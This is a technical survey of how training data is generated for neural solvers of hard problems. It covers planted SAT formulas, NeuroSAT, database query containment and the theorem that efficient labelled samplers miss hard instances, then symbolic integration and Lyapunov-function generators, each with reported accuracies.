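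In *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT*, Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová (2012) used weights like those of Jia and colleagues to extend quiet planting to satisfiability. The size bias remains, but it depends on a weighted count of solutions instead of $N(x)$. In balanced planting, this weighted count varies little between large formulas as long as the density is low enough. The table shows the densities at which this stops, according to their calculations, which are also non-rigorous.

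| Literals per clause | Planting is quiet up to density | Satisfiability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| 4 | 8.40 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 19.30 | 21.12 |
| 6 | 41.3 | 43.4 |

For 3-SAT, densities from 2.99 to 4.27 include the formulas that solvers find hardest, and the bias remains there. Single literals no longer reveal the hidden assignment, but pairs do, because two literals in the same clause are both true or both false under $A$ in only 38% of cases, instead of the 50% expected by chance. Above a density of 2.99, an algorithm that uses the same weights can amplify these correlations until its estimates lean towards the hidden assignment.

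Allowing only clauses with one or three true literals, and making all four patterns equally likely, balances the pairs too. But each clause then has an odd number of true literals, which can be written as a linear equation, and Gaussian elimination solves the resulting system quickly. Ahmadi and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to prevent this.

*On the Complexity of Random Satisfiability Problems with Planted Solutions* (2013) ranks plantings by quietness. For the quietest kind with $k$ literals per clause, Ahmadi and colleagues describe a barrier at about $n^{k/2}$ clauses, below which algorithms that only estimate averages over the clauses cannot efficiently distinguish planted formulas from random ones. Their own method can hide several solutions at chosen distances from one another, and a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA has used the resulting formulas to test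 solvers.

These guarantees are less useful for training. For 3-SAT, the barrier is at $n^{1.5}$ clauses, far above the satisfiability threshold of $4.27n$ for large $n$. Most of the range the guarantees cover is therefore at densities where random formulas have no solutions, and planted formulas there are satisfiable but resemble unsatisfiable ones.

### Labels from a solver

Solver labelling avoids the size bias because the formulas are generated before they are solved. In *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018) used it to train NeuroSAT, a network that represents each literal and clause as a list of numbers and repeatedly updates each list using those of connected literals and clauses. To make a training pair, they added random clauses of varying length one at a time, running the solver MiniSat after each, until the formula became unsatisfiable.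 Negating one literal in the last clause made the formula satisfiable again. The two formulas in a pair differed only in the sign of that literal, so the network could not tell them apart by crude statistics such as length.

Selsam and colleagues trained a network on millions of formulas with 10 to 40 variables, each labeled only as satisfiable or not. The network correctly classified 85% of new formulas with 40 variables. It seemed to classify a formula as satisfiable only after finding a solution, and the researchers could read a correct assignment from its internal state for 70% of the satisfiable formulas.

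NeuroSAT solved under 10% of satisfiable formulas with 200 variables when run for the 26 rounds used in training, and 25% when run for four times as many. It also solved 85% of 4,888 satisfiable formulas that encoded problems about small graphs, so some of what it had learned applied beyond the generator that produced its training formulas.

A second experiment shows how easily a generator can undo this. Selsam and colleagues trained the same network on data in which every unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions. The network reached 100% accuracy, apparently by memorizing the contradictions, and the researchers found no evidence that it had learned a general way to recognize unsatisfiable formulas.

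Labelling formulas with a solver becomes too slow as the formulas grow. In *Target-Aware Data Augmentation for SAT Prediction*, Gal, Ascher and Haber (2026) measured the time needed to produce one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula near the threshold, both with the modern solver CaDiCaL and with their own planting method. The solver times for 500 and 1,000 variables are extrapolations.

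| Variables | Labelling with CaDiCaL | Planting |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 milliseconds | 4 milliseconds |
| 200 | 0.5 seconds | 7 milliseconds |
| 250 | 4 seconds | 9 milliseconds |
| 500 | about a day | 19 milliseconds |
| 1,000 | about 300,000 years | 39 milliseconds |

They also compared two kinds of planted training data. The first consisted of ordinary planted formulas and unsatisfiable ones built around a contradiction. A network trained on this data classified benchmark formulas with 10 to 40 variables only slightly better than chance, however many examples it received. The other kind matched several statistics of the benchmark, including how many true literals its clauses contain. With 10,000 of these examples, the network classified 64% of the formulas correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Its proposed assignments satisfied 94% of the clauses in satisfiable formulas, but a random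 assignment satisfies 87.5% on average.

The improved generator's unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas are still easy to recognize because each includes all eight possible clauses on the same three variables. A program that only checks for these eight clauses would label every generated formula correctly, but it would be useless on large random formulas, which almost never contain them. Other contradictions would be harder to detect, but Yehuda and colleagues proved that if NP ≠ coNP, no efficient generator of correctly labelled formulas can cover them all.

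### Learned solvers in 2026

Recent networks mostly train without solutions. *Goal-Aware Neural SAT Solver* (2021) introduced QuerySAT, which proposes an assignment at each step, measures how well it satisfies the clauses and uses the result in the next step. For a clause whose literals the network makes true with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, a typical training loss is

$$-\log\bigl(1-(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1-p_3)\bigr).$$

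This is a smooth version of the verifier's test, computable for any formula without a label. In *Benchmarking Graph Neural Networks in Solving Hard Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Skenderi, Buffoni and colleagues (2026) trained NeuroSAT with and without supervision, and the unsupervised version solved far more formulas. One likely reason is that a solver's label gives just one of many possible solutions.

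Their benchmark consists of random formulas on both sides of the threshold. For each method, the table gives the share of satisfiable test formulas with up to 256 variables that it solved, and an estimate of the highest density at which it would still solve very large formulas. The figures in the third row come from *Tiny Recursive Message Passing* (Salvatori, Forasassi and colleagues, 2026), which tested a newer network on the same benchmark. The last two rows are classical methods without learning. Focused Metropolis search picks a random unsatisfied clause and tries flipping one of its variables, while simulated annealing tries flipping variables anywhere in the formula.

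| Method | 3-SAT solved | 4-SAT solved | Density limit, 3-SAT | Density limit, 4-SAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroSAT, unsupervised | 84.5% | 47.5% | 3.8 | at most 8.1 |
| QuerySAT | 92.4% | 66.6% | 4.1 | 9.1 |
| Salvatori and colleagues | 95.6% | 72.9% | not estimated | not estimated |
| Simulated annealing | 98.8% | 82.6% | 4.1 | 9.5 |
| Focused Metropolis search | 99.98% | 95.2% | 4.2 | 9.8 |

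The networks come closest to matching the classical methods on 3-SAT, which most earlier studies used, and fall well behind on 4-SAT. They are also slower. On 3-SAT formulas with 1,024 variables, QuerySAT took 134 seconds on average and focused Metropolis search took less than 2.

These test formulas have up to 256 variables and come from the same generator as the training data. Salvatori and colleagues also tested networks on formulas larger than those used in training. Their best network for medium-sized 3-SAT formulas, with 40 to 200 variables, solved 76% of those but only 30% of formulas with 200 to 300 variables. A variant that makes 64 attempts and keeps the one it scores highest solved 45% of the larger formulas, compared with 11% for NeuroSAT. CaDiCaL takes only seconds to produce a labelled pair with 250 variables.

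Learned predictions have been more useful inside classical solvers, which can tolerate wrong guesses. In *Guiding High-Performance SAT Solvers with Unsat-Core Predictions* (2019), a network based on NeuroSAT learned to predict which variables take part in a contradiction. MiniSat solved 10% more problems from the 2018 SAT solver competition within the standard 5,000-second limit when it used these predictions to help choose which variable to try next.

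## Database query containment: what efficient generators must leave out

Unless NP = coNP, any efficient generator of correctly labelled instances of an NP-hard problem must leave some instances out. Yehuda and colleagues proved this theorem and also tested how far a biased generator can mislead people who train on its data, using a problem from databases.

### Query containment

Suppose a database has a table $M$ of messages, in which each row gives a sender, a recipient and a day. Here are two queries:

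$$p(x) = M(x, x, y)$$
$$q(x) = M(x, y, z)$$

Query $p$ returns everyone who has sent a message to themselves, and $q$ returns everyone who has sent a message to anybody. Whatever rows the table has, everyone $p$ returns is also returned by $q$, so $p$ is contained in $q$, written $p \subseteq q$. But $q$ is not contained in $p$, because if the table's only row is (Ann, Ben, Monday), then $q$ returns Ann and $p$ returns nobody.

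A conjunctive query joins several such conditions with "and". For example, $M(x,y,z)$ and $M(y,x,z)$ together pick out people who exchanged messages with someone on the same day. Given two conjunctive queries $p$ and $q$, the containment problem is to decide whether $p \subseteq q$ for every possible database. Database software can use the answer to remove redundant conditions or reuse stored results.

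In 1977 Ashok Chandra and Philip Merlin proved that $p \subseteq q$ exactly when one can replace the variables of $q$ with variables of $p$, leaving $x$ unchanged, so that every condition of $q$ becomes a condition of $p$. In the example, replacing $y$ with $x$ and $z$ with $y$ turns $M(x,y,z)$ into $M(x,x,y)$. Such a replacement is a short certificate for "yes". But if $q$ has ten variables besides $x$ and $p$ has ten in total, there are $10^{10}$ possible replacements. Deciding containment is NP-complete, and nobody knows of short certificates for every "no".

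### Fifteen million examples from a small seed set

The queries in the experiment refer to two tables with three columns each and use up to 33 variables. Nearly all pairs of such queries written at random may have the same answer, so Yehuda and colleagues looked for a distribution with about as many "yes" answers as "no" answers. They measured how constrained a query is by dividing its number of conditions by the number of variables available to it. Containment is very likely when $q$ is far less constrained than $p$, and very unlikely otherwise. The answers balance when $q$'s measure is about 2/15 of $p$'s, for example when $p$ has 15 conditions on 5 variables and $q$ has 4 conditions on 10 variables. The same procedure produces the "yes" and the "no" pairs, so superficial features such as length should not reveal the answer.

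A theorem prover, a program that searches for logical proofs, labelled a seed set of pairs. Because this labelling is slow, label-preserving augmentation produced 99 variants of each seed by making changes that cannot alter its label. Each seed therefore yields 100 samples, so 15 million samples require only about 150,000 runs of the prover.

The permitted changes depend on the label. If $p \subseteq q$, one can safely make $p$ narrower, so that it returns fewer results, or make $q$ broader. If $p$ is not contained in $q$, one can safely make $p$ broader or $q$ narrower. The table lists the changes and the query to which each applies.

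| Change | Effect on the query | In a "yes" pair | In a "no" pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge two variables into one | narrower | $p$ | $q$ |
| Add a condition | narrower | $p$ | $q$ |
| Split a variable into two | broader | $q$ | $p$ |
| Delete a condition | broader | $q$ | not used |
| Shuffle the conditions | none | $p$ or $q$ | $p$ or $q$ |

These changes undo the balance of the original distribution. In "yes" pairs, $p$ gains conditions and $q$ loses them, while in "no" pairs, $q$ gains conditions and $p$ never does. A network can therefore improve its guesses by comparing the two queries' lengths or numbers of variables, without looking for a replacement of variables. Shuffling avoids this problem because it preserves either label, but it produces nothing that differs much from the seed.

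Yehuda and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one symbol at a time, on 15 million samples. It reached 94.2% accuracy on test data from the same generator, but its accuracy fell on two test sets that had not come from the augmentation procedure. The first test alone would therefore have given too high an estimate of how well the network decides containment.

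On one of these sets, ALL-CQC, more than 90% of the answers are "no", so a program that always answers "no" scores above 90%. Accuracy on this set is therefore hard to compare with the 94.2%. A different mix of labels can lower a network's score even if the network is just as accurate on each kind of pair. Suppose half the pairs in the first test were "no" and the network made all its errors on those. It would then have been wrong on 11.6% of the "no" pairs, and would score 88.4% on a set containing only "no" pairs. The change in labels could not lower accuracy further, so a larger drop would have to come from the queries themselves.

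The experiment shows that one augmentation method is biased on queries of limited size. It doesn't test the theorem, which covers all efficient generators and constrains them only as instances grow. A method that changed the queries differently might have introduced less bias.

### Random bits as certificates

The proof of the main lemma uses the fact that a generator's random bits record how it arrived at a label. Let $S$ be an efficient sampler that turns a string $r$ of random bits into an instance $x$ with a correct label, where $r$ is at most polynomially longer than $x$. Let $A$ be the set of instances that $S$ can output with the label "yes", and $B$ the set it can output with the label "no". The argument has four steps.

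1. If $x$ is in $A$, some string $r$ makes $S$ output $x$ with the label "yes". This string is a certificate, because a verifier can run $S$ on it and compare the output with $x$. So $A$ is in NP.
2. If $x$ is in $B$, a string that makes $S$ output $x$ with the label "no" is a certificate in the same way. So $B$ is in NP too.
3. No instance is in both sets, because the labels are correct. Within the sampled task, which is to tell members of $A$ from members of $B$, both answers therefore have short certificates.
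4. Suppose the sampled task were NP-hard. Then an efficient function $f$ would turn every satisfiable formula into a member of $A$ and every unsatisfiable formula into a member of $B$. Given an unsatisfiable formula $\varphi$, a string that makes $S$ output $f(\varphi)$ with the label "no" would be a short proof that $\varphi$ is unsatisfiable. Every unsatisfiable formula would have such a proof, so NP would equal coNP.

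If NP ≠ coNP, an efficient sampler for an NP-hard problem always draws from a part of the problem that is not NP-hard.

A sampler for subset sum can produce only correct labels and still omit many instances. Suppose it plants a subset for each "yes" instance, and for each "no" instance lists only even numbers and makes the target odd. A model can reach 100% accuracy on this sampler's output by answering "no" exactly when the numbers are all even and the target is odd. But given the list 14, 23, 31, 38, 52 and 67 with the target 122, that model answers "yes", although no subset has that sum. The programmer can add other kinds of "no" instance, such as multiples of three with a target that is not a multiple of three, or targets larger than the sum of the whole list. Each kind has a short proof that there is no solution. The lemma implies that adding such kinds can never make an efficient sampler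 cover all the "no" instances.

The lemma still applies under label-preserving augmentation. If a program contains a fixed set of seeds, the certificate for each variant is its seed's index and the list of changes made to that seed. An efficient sampler can even run an exponential-time solver, but only on seeds whose length is about the logarithm of the final instances' length. The larger instances built from these seeds still have short certificates.

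### Complete samplers and test instances

If the sampler is complete, $A$ and $B$ together contain all instances, so the original problem is in both NP and coNP. Therefore, no NP-hard problem has an efficient complete sampler unless NP = coNP.

For this theorem, Yehuda and colleagues draw on Laura Sanchis's *On the complexity of test case generation for NP-hard problems* (1990), which is about testing algorithms. To measure how often a fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem errs, a tester needs instances with known answers. If a generator leaves out whole kinds of instances, it may miss the ones on which the heuristic fails. This problem is the same whether a programmer wrote the heuristic or training produced it.

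For problems such as subset sum, planting can produce every "yes" instance, so only "no" instances need be missing. Infinitely many must be missing, since a programmer could add a finite number to the sampler as a table. The missing instances also cannot all have short certificates, because those certificates and the sampler's random strings would together give a certificate for every "no" instance.

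The theorem does not restrict how often the generator outputs each instance, and it assumes that all labels are correct. Karg, Köbler and Schuler (1999), in *The Complexity of Generating Test Instances*, had already studied generators with requirements on both points. Each of their generators must output every instance as often as it occurs in the target distribution, up to a polynomial factor. It outputs each instance with either a solution or a blank, which means "no solution".

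They distinguish two types:

- A *Las Vegas* generator never outputs a blank for an instance that has a solution. If an NP-complete problem has such a generator for the uniform distribution, then NP = coNP. The proof again uses the random bits as certificates.
- A *Monte Carlo* generator may output a blank for a solvable instance, but only in a tiny share of that instance's appearances, smaller than $1/q(n)$ for every polynomial $q$ once $n$ is large. If an NP-complete problem has one for the uniform distribution, the polynomial hierarchy collapses to its second level, which most theorists doubt.

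For the second result, a string that leads to a blank no longer proves that the instance is unsolvable, so Karg and colleagues count such strings instead. An unsolvable instance $x$ always appears with a blank, whereas a solvable one almost never does. They show that, for long enough instances, at least 32 times as many random strings lead to $x$ with a blank if $x$ is unsolvable as if it is solvable.

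A powerful prover can convince a sceptic that the number is large. The sceptic picks a random test that only a small share of strings pass, and asks for a string that passes it and makes the generator output $x$ with a blank. The sceptic sets this share so that the expected number of such strings is at least 4 if $x$ is unsolvable and at most 1/4 if it is solvable. The prover then succeeds with probability at least 3/4 in the first case and at most 1/4 in the second. This would give short interactive proofs of unsolvability for an NP-complete problem, which by earlier theorems implies the collapse.

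The obstacle therefore remains even if the generator sometimes produces wrong labels, as long as they are rare for *every* solvable instance. The result does not cover a generator that always mislabels a small set of instances.

### Which kind of reduction the lemma covers

The sampled task is a promise problem, meaning that a solver only has to be right on certain inputs, here the members of $A$ and $B$. These sets are both in NP and have no members in common, so they form a disjoint NP-pair. *Survey of Disjoint NP-Pairs* explains that an algorithm for such a pair may behave arbitrarily on all other inputs, which for a trained model are the instances its generator never produces.

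This affects what "NP-hard" means in the lemma. Step 4 uses a many-one reduction, which turns each formula into a single instance of the sampled task with the same answer. A Turing reduction can use many instances, each chosen based on earlier answers, and compute the result from all the answers. The proof still works if every instance is in $A$ or $B$, because a random string can certify each answer. If some instances fall outside the promise, their answers may have no certificate, and the proof fails.

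A reduction can work even when some of its queries break the promise and get arbitrary answers. One example uses the problem of identifying which of two formulas is satisfiable, given the promise that exactly one is. A satisfying assignment is a short certificate for either answer, yet a program that solves this problem can be used to solve SAT. Given a formula, one sets the first variable to true in one copy and false in another, runs the program on the two copies, keeps the copy it picks, and repeats with the next variable. If both copies are satisfiable, either answer works. If neither is, the original formula is unsatisfiable, which one detects by checking the final assignment.

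When both formulas are satisfiable, this example has certificates for both answers, so it is not a disjoint NP-pair. That cannot happen with a sampler whose labels are correct. Whether such a reduction could work for a disjoint NP-pair is an old question from cryptography. Even, Selman and Yacobi, in *The Complexity of Promise Problems with Applications to Public-Key Cryptography*, introduced a notion of Turing reduction between promise problems to study how hard ciphers are to break. They conjectured that every disjoint NP-pair has at least one solution, a set that contains $A$ and excludes $B$, that is not NP-hard under Turing reductions. If they are right, no public-key cryptosystem is NP-hard to break. The lemma rules out NP-hardness of the sampled task under many-one reductions and under Turing reductions whose queries all satisfy the promise. Ruling it out under Turing reductions in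 general would require assuming something like this conjecture.

### A problem that the first bit seems to solve

Yehuda and colleagues also describe an extreme case, a constructed NP-hard language. A language is a set of strings, and the task is to decide whether a given string belongs to it. In this language, the first bit gives the correct label for practically every string that an efficient generator can output. A model trained on such data could score almost 100% by reading that bit, without learning anything about the hard part.

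The construction needs an NP-hard set $L_1$ whose members efficient generators almost never output. To build it, Yehuda and colleagues adapt a 2016 proof by Itsykson and colleagues that generators with more time can produce distributions that faster generators cannot approximate. Let $U$ be a generator that picks one of the first $g(n)$ programs in a list of all randomized programs and runs it for about $n^{\sqrt{\log n}}$ steps, slightly more than polynomial time. Then for infinitely many lengths $n$, there is a set of strings $K_n$ such that some slower generator almost always outputs a member of $K_n$, but $U$ does so with probability at most $\varepsilon(n)$, which tends to zero. Once $n is large enough, any given polynomial-time generator is among the first $g(n)$ programs, so $U$ runs it with probability at least $1/g(n)$. That generator can therefore output a member of $K_n$ with probability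 at most $g(n)\,\varepsilon(n)$, which also tends to zero if $g$ grows slowly enough. $L_1$ is the union of all the sets $K_n$.

This proves that efficient generators rarely produce members of $L_1$, but not that $L_1$ is NP-hard. There is reason to doubt that it is NP-hard under many-one reductions. A reduction from SAT would map every satisfiable formula to a member of $L_1$. A generator could then easily generate satisfiable formulas by planting solutions and apply the reduction to each. All its outputs would belong to $L_1$, which would contradict the construction unless the reduction shrank long formulas to very short strings. The first-bit example should therefore count as unproven, but the lemma and the theorem on complete samplers do not depend on it.

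### Hard samples and harmless gaps

The paper's abstract calls the sampled task an "easier sub-problem". This is correct in the lemma's sense, but a problem that is not NP-hard can still have no known efficient algorithm. Factoring is the standard example. Its yes/no form asks whether a number $n$ has a prime factor below a given bound. The list of all prime factors certifies either answer, so the problem is in both NP and coNP. Karg and colleagues give an explicit Las Vegas generator for the search form. A network trained on the output of an efficient generator may therefore face a task as hard as breaking RSA. The subset sum sampler above is at the other extreme, since a parity check solves everything it produces, but the lemma does not distinguish between the two cases.

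Missing instances also need not affect a model's average accuracy. Consider random 3-SAT formulas with 1,000 variables and 10,000 clauses. The average number of solutions, $2^n(7/8)^m$, is about $10^{-279}$, and the probability that such a formula is satisfiable is no larger. A generator that labels all of these formulas unsatisfiable will in practice never make a mistake, and its examples are representative, even though SAT is NP-hard. The theorem about Monte Carlo generators does not rule out this generator, because it mislabels each satisfiable formula every time. The same method fails near the satisfiability threshold, where both labels are common, but NP ≠ coNP alone does not settle whether some other efficient generator could come close to that distribution.

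Yehuda and colleagues argue that approaches which need a dense, uniform sample of the target distribution cannot solve computationally hard problems. The theorem supports this if the goal is to be right on every instance. If a model only has to do well on average, the argument also needs evidence that the missing instances make up a substantial share of the target distribution.

György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) discuss the difference between these two goals in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. They note that rare inputs do little harm to average accuracy, since an input that is rare in training is also rare in a test from the same distribution. But they argue that a system for deductive reasoning should be correct on all inputs, a goal called exact learning. Their evidence includes a 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues in which transformers solved simple logical problems perfectly on new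 examples from the training distribution but dropped to chance on another distribution. The LSTM in the containment experiment failed in a similar way.

A complete sampler would not be enough for exact learning either. Consider strings of $d$ bits whose two halves are read as binary numbers. One rule answers "yes" if the left number is at least as large as the right, and another only if it is strictly larger. Uniformly random strings with correct labels are easy to generate for both rules, and every string can appear. But the rules disagree only when the two numbers are equal, which has probability $2^{-50}$ for 100-bit strings. György and colleagues prove that any learner given fewer than $2^{49}$ examples will, for at least one of the two rules, fail to identify it with probability at least 1/4. A learner that picks the wrong rule will still answer almost all random strings correctly.

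### Search tasks need only "yes" instances

All the results about complete samplers depend on "no" labels, which many search tasks don't need. A model that looks for satisfying assignments can train on satisfiable formulas alone and abstain when it fails to find an assignment for a new formula. For query containment, each training example would pair two queries with the replacement of variables that proves containment.

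Planting can often cover all solvable instances. Abadi and colleagues give the example of networks with a Hamiltonian circuit, a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The generator draws a random circuit and then adds each other possible connection with probability 1/2. Every network with such a circuit can appear, though those with many circuits are overrepresented, as is usual with planting. The generator can therefore produce every solvable instance of an NP-complete problem, which is consistent with the belief that NP ≠ coNP.

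It is harder to guarantee that each solvable instance appears often enough. In 1994, Osamu Watanabe proposed that a generator of solved test instances should output each instance at least a polynomial fraction as often as it occurs among the solvable instances of the target distribution. As Karg and colleagues recount, he proved that some search problems whose solutions can be checked efficiently have no such generator unless RE = NE, an exponential-time counterpart of the claim that efficient randomized algorithms can solve every problem in NP.

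Karg and colleagues asked how much help from a solver would overcome this. A generator that can ask a solver for an NP-complete problem polynomially many yes/no questions can meet Watanabe's requirement for every search problem, even if it must ask them all at once. If the number of questions grows only like $\log n$, the solver doesn't help, because the generator could instead guess all the answers, be right with probability at least $1/p(n)$ for some polynomial $p$, and use the verifier to discard any pair in which the solution is wrong.

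## Integrals and Lyapunov functions: generating the problem from its answer

To integrate a function $f$ is to find a function $F$ whose derivative is $f$. A program can differentiate any formula by applying a few fixed rules, but integration has no such simple recipe, and many functions, such as $e^{x^2}$, have no integral that can be written with the usual functions. One can still make a solved integration problem by writing down a random $F$ and differentiating it. Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, used this form of planting to train a transformer on tens of millions of integrals.

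### Three ways to make a solved integral

Lample and Charton compared three generators. The forward generator is a form of solver labelling. It draws a random function with up to 15 operators, passes it to SymPy, a free program for manipulating formulas, and discards the function if SymPy cannot integrate it. The backward generator draws a random function and differentiates it. The third generator uses integration by parts:

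$$\int F g = FG - \int fG,$$

where $f$ and $g$ are the derivatives of $F$ and $G$. It draws $F$ and $G$ at random and looks up whether its collection already contains the integral of $fG$. If so, the formula gives the integral of $Fg$ without a solver. For example, with $F = x$ and $G = -\cos x$, the known integral of $-\cos x$ yields the integral of $x \sin x$.

They added this generator because the backward one almost never produces simple problems like $x^3 \sin x$. Its integral is $-x^3\cos x + 3x^2 \sin x + 6x\cos x - 6 \sin x$, and a random draw is very unlikely to produce a 15-operator expression whose terms cancel this neatly when differentiated.

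| Generator | Training pairs | Average length of the function | Average length of its integral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 20 million | 19 symbols | 50 symbols |
| Backward | 40 million | 70 symbols | 21 symbols |
| Integration by parts | 20 million | 18 symbols | 26 symbols |

Planting favours integration problems with short answers. With logical formulas, it favours problems with many solutions, but that bias does not arise here because a function has only one integral, apart from an added constant.

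The next table shows how models did on each generator's test problems. The network proposed 50 answers per problem, and a problem counted as solved if at least one was correct.

| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | Integration-by-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

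Lample and Charton attribute the low scores on data from a different generator to the difference in expression lengths. A model trained on backward data learns that integration tends to shorten expressions, which is false for forward data.

### Davis's critique and later tests

On 500 backward problems, the transformer solved 99.6%, while the commercial program Mathematica solved 84% with a limit of 30 seconds per problem. Davis (2019), in *The Use of Deep Learning for Symbolic Integration*, objected that this comparison used only backward problems. The expression $\sin(\sin(\sin(\sin x)))$ has five symbols and its derivative has 17, and for most expressions the length of the derivative grows at least with the square of the original length. The test therefore measured how well the programs integrate very long functions that have much shorter integrals. Davis saw no reason for Mathematica's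 developers to have given this niche much priority.

Davis also listed problems that the generators practically never produce. The function $\sin^2(e^{e^x}) + \cos^2(e^{e^x})$ looks difficult but always equals 1, so its integral is $x$. The backward generator simplifies every derivative, so it cannot produce this function. The generators also practically never produce the sum of a typical forward problem and a typical backward one. Davis suspected that the network might also rely on accidental features of the data, such as the fixed order in which a differentiation program writes the factors of a derivative. Most complicated functions have no integral that can be written using the usual functions. Mathematica stops without an answer on these, but the network always returns one, which is wrong. Differentiating the wrong answer reveals the error only if a program can tell whether two complicated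 expressions are equal.

Some of these gaps are easy to close. Davis himself suggested supplying the missing simplification problems with a program that rewrites simple expressions as complicated equivalents. Training on data from all three generators raised accuracy to at least 94% on each test set. However, *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) points out that mixing the data may just teach a network both sets of patterns.

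*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (Welleck, West and colleagues, 2021) tested the model trained on all three. It integrated $30\cos(39x)$ correctly, but for $17\cos(83x)$ it answered $\frac{1}{17}\sin(83x)$ instead of $\frac{17}{83}\sin(83x)$. With random coefficients up to 100, its first answer was wrong for 28% of such functions. The researchers then added together problems the model had solved. The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so these should have been no harder, but the model's first answer was wrong for 15% of sums of two problems and 79% of sums of four, even though the sums were within the lengths seen in training. On functions with 35 operators, the model was wrong 59% of the time.

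Checking more answers reduced some of these failures. For functions of the form $k_1 e^{k_2 x}$, the failure rate fell from about 30% with one answer to 3% with 500. For sums of two powers of $x$, it fell only from 85% to 71% with 50 answers. In 92% of failures on forward problems, the model assigned a higher probability to its own wrong answer than to the correct one, so a more complete search for the most probable answer would not have corrected them.

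The original test sets could not have revealed this. According to Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026), in *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, up to 74% of the test expressions differ from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. They describe two newer generators by Barket and colleagues, based on two classical integration methods, the Risch algorithm and a variant of it. These generators supply pairs whose function and integral have similar lengths, which the original data lacked. Barket and colleagues also gave networks a safer task, choosing which of the 12 integration methods in the program Maple to apply. Even on this task, an independent set of problems exposed weaknesses that the generated problems had not.

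### What a Lyapunov function certifies

For integrals, solvers at least provide a second source of examples. For Lyapunov functions, solvers exist only for special cases. These functions prove that a dynamical system is stable. Such a system consists of equations for how fast each variable changes, given the current values of all the variables. Here is one with two variables, where $\dot{x}$ and $\dot{y}$ are the rates of change of $x$ and $y$:

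$$\dot{x} = -2x - 6y - 2xy^2, \qquad \dot{y} = 3x - 3x^2y.$$

At the origin both rates are zero, so a system that starts there stays there. The origin is stable if a system that starts close enough to it also stays close forever. It is hard to tell from the equations whether this is so, but the function $V = x^2 + 2y^2$ proves it. By the chain rule, $V$ changes at the rate

$$\dot{V} = 2x\,\dot{x} + 4y\,\dot{y} = -4x^2 - 16x^2y^2,$$

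which is never positive. The curves on which $V$ is constant are ellipses around the origin, and since $V$ never increases, a system that starts inside one of them can never leave it.

A global Lyapunov function is zero at the origin and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far from the origin, and never increases as the system evolves. Aleksandr Lyapunov proved in 1892 that a system with such a function is stable. Many stable systems have infinitely many Lyapunov functions, but not every plausible candidate works. For the system above, $x^2 + y^2$ fails because it increases at $x = -0.1$, $y = 1$.

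Nobody knows a general method for finding Lyapunov functions. For small polynomial systems, solvers can fix the degree of $V$ and search for coefficients that make both $V$ and $-\dot{V}$ sums of squared polynomials, which are never negative. In the example, $-\dot{V} = (2x)^2 + (4xy)^2$. But the computation grows quickly with the number of variables, and some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function.

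### Building a stable system around its certificate

Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, trained transformers on systems they had built around a chosen $V$. Their generator could produce the example above as follows:

1. Choose a random $V$ with its only minimum at the origin, here $x^2 + 2y^2$.
2. Compute its gradient $\nabla V$, the vector that points in the direction of steepest increase. Here it is $(2x, 4y)$.
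3. Choose a vector perpendicular to the gradient, here $(-2y, x)$, and multiply it by a random function, here $3 + xy$. Movement in this direction leaves $V$ unchanged.
4. Reverse the gradient and multiply each component by the square of a random function. With the functions 1 and $x$, this gives $(-2x, -4x^2y)$. Movement in this direction never increases $V$.
5. Add the two vectors to get $\dot{x} = -2x - 2y(3+xy)$ and $\dot{y} = -4x^2y + x(3+xy)$.
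6. Expand and simplify, which gives the equations above.

With more variables, the generator can use several perpendicular vectors. It repeats steps 2 to 6 five times for each $V$, so that five different systems share the same answer.

One could skip most of this procedure by setting $f = -\nabla V$, where $f$ is the vector of rates. In the example, the system would be $\dot{x} = -2x$, $\dot{y} = -4y$. A system built this way is always valid, but it can be solved just by reversing the signs and integrating, which in the example gives $x^2 + 2y^2$ again. A model trained on such data would learn integration instead of the harder task. Alfarano and colleagues cite Yehuda and colleagues' warning that generators may cover only an easier subproblem. The perpendicular part and the random multipliers avoid this restriction, because any system for which $V$ never increases is the sum of a part along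 the gradient and a part perpendicular to it.

The answer can also remain visible in the problem. Suppose the task is to find the roots of a polynomial. A generator that outputs

$$2(X^2+1)(X-3)(X-5)(X-7)$$

teaches a model to read off 3, 5 and 7, whereas the expanded form $2X^5 - 30X^4 + 144X^3 - 240X^2 + 142X - 210$ contains no such clue. With Lyapunov functions, the danger lies in step 3. The textbook method for choosing perpendicular vectors scales them to length 1, so the factor $1/\lVert\nabla V\rVert$ would appear in the equations. In the example this is $1/\sqrt{4x^2 + 16y^2}$, from which one can easily guess $V$. Alfarano and colleagues therefore used unscaled vectors, simple enough for most traces of $\nabla V$ to disappear in step 6.

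### Accuracy within and across generators

The main training set contained a million polynomial systems with two to five equations. For comparison, Alfarano and colleagues also made forward data by drawing random polynomial systems with two or three equations and keeping those for which a sum-of-squares solver found a solution. This produced one set of 100,000 systems with Lyapunov functions and another of 300,000 systems with barrier functions, which may be zero away from the origin and are easier to find.

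The table shows the share of test systems for which at least one of 50 proposed functions passed an external check.

| Training data | Backward test | Forward test, Lyapunov | Forward test, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| Backward plus 300 forward barrier examples | 99% | 83% | 89% |
| Forward, Lyapunov | 10% | 88% | 28% |
| Forward, barrier | 15% | 93% | 98% |

The check is slower than differentiating an integral. When Alfarano and colleagues ran it on correct functions for polynomial systems, it did not finish within ten minutes for 10% of them. They count unfinished checks as failures, so the true accuracies may be somewhat higher.

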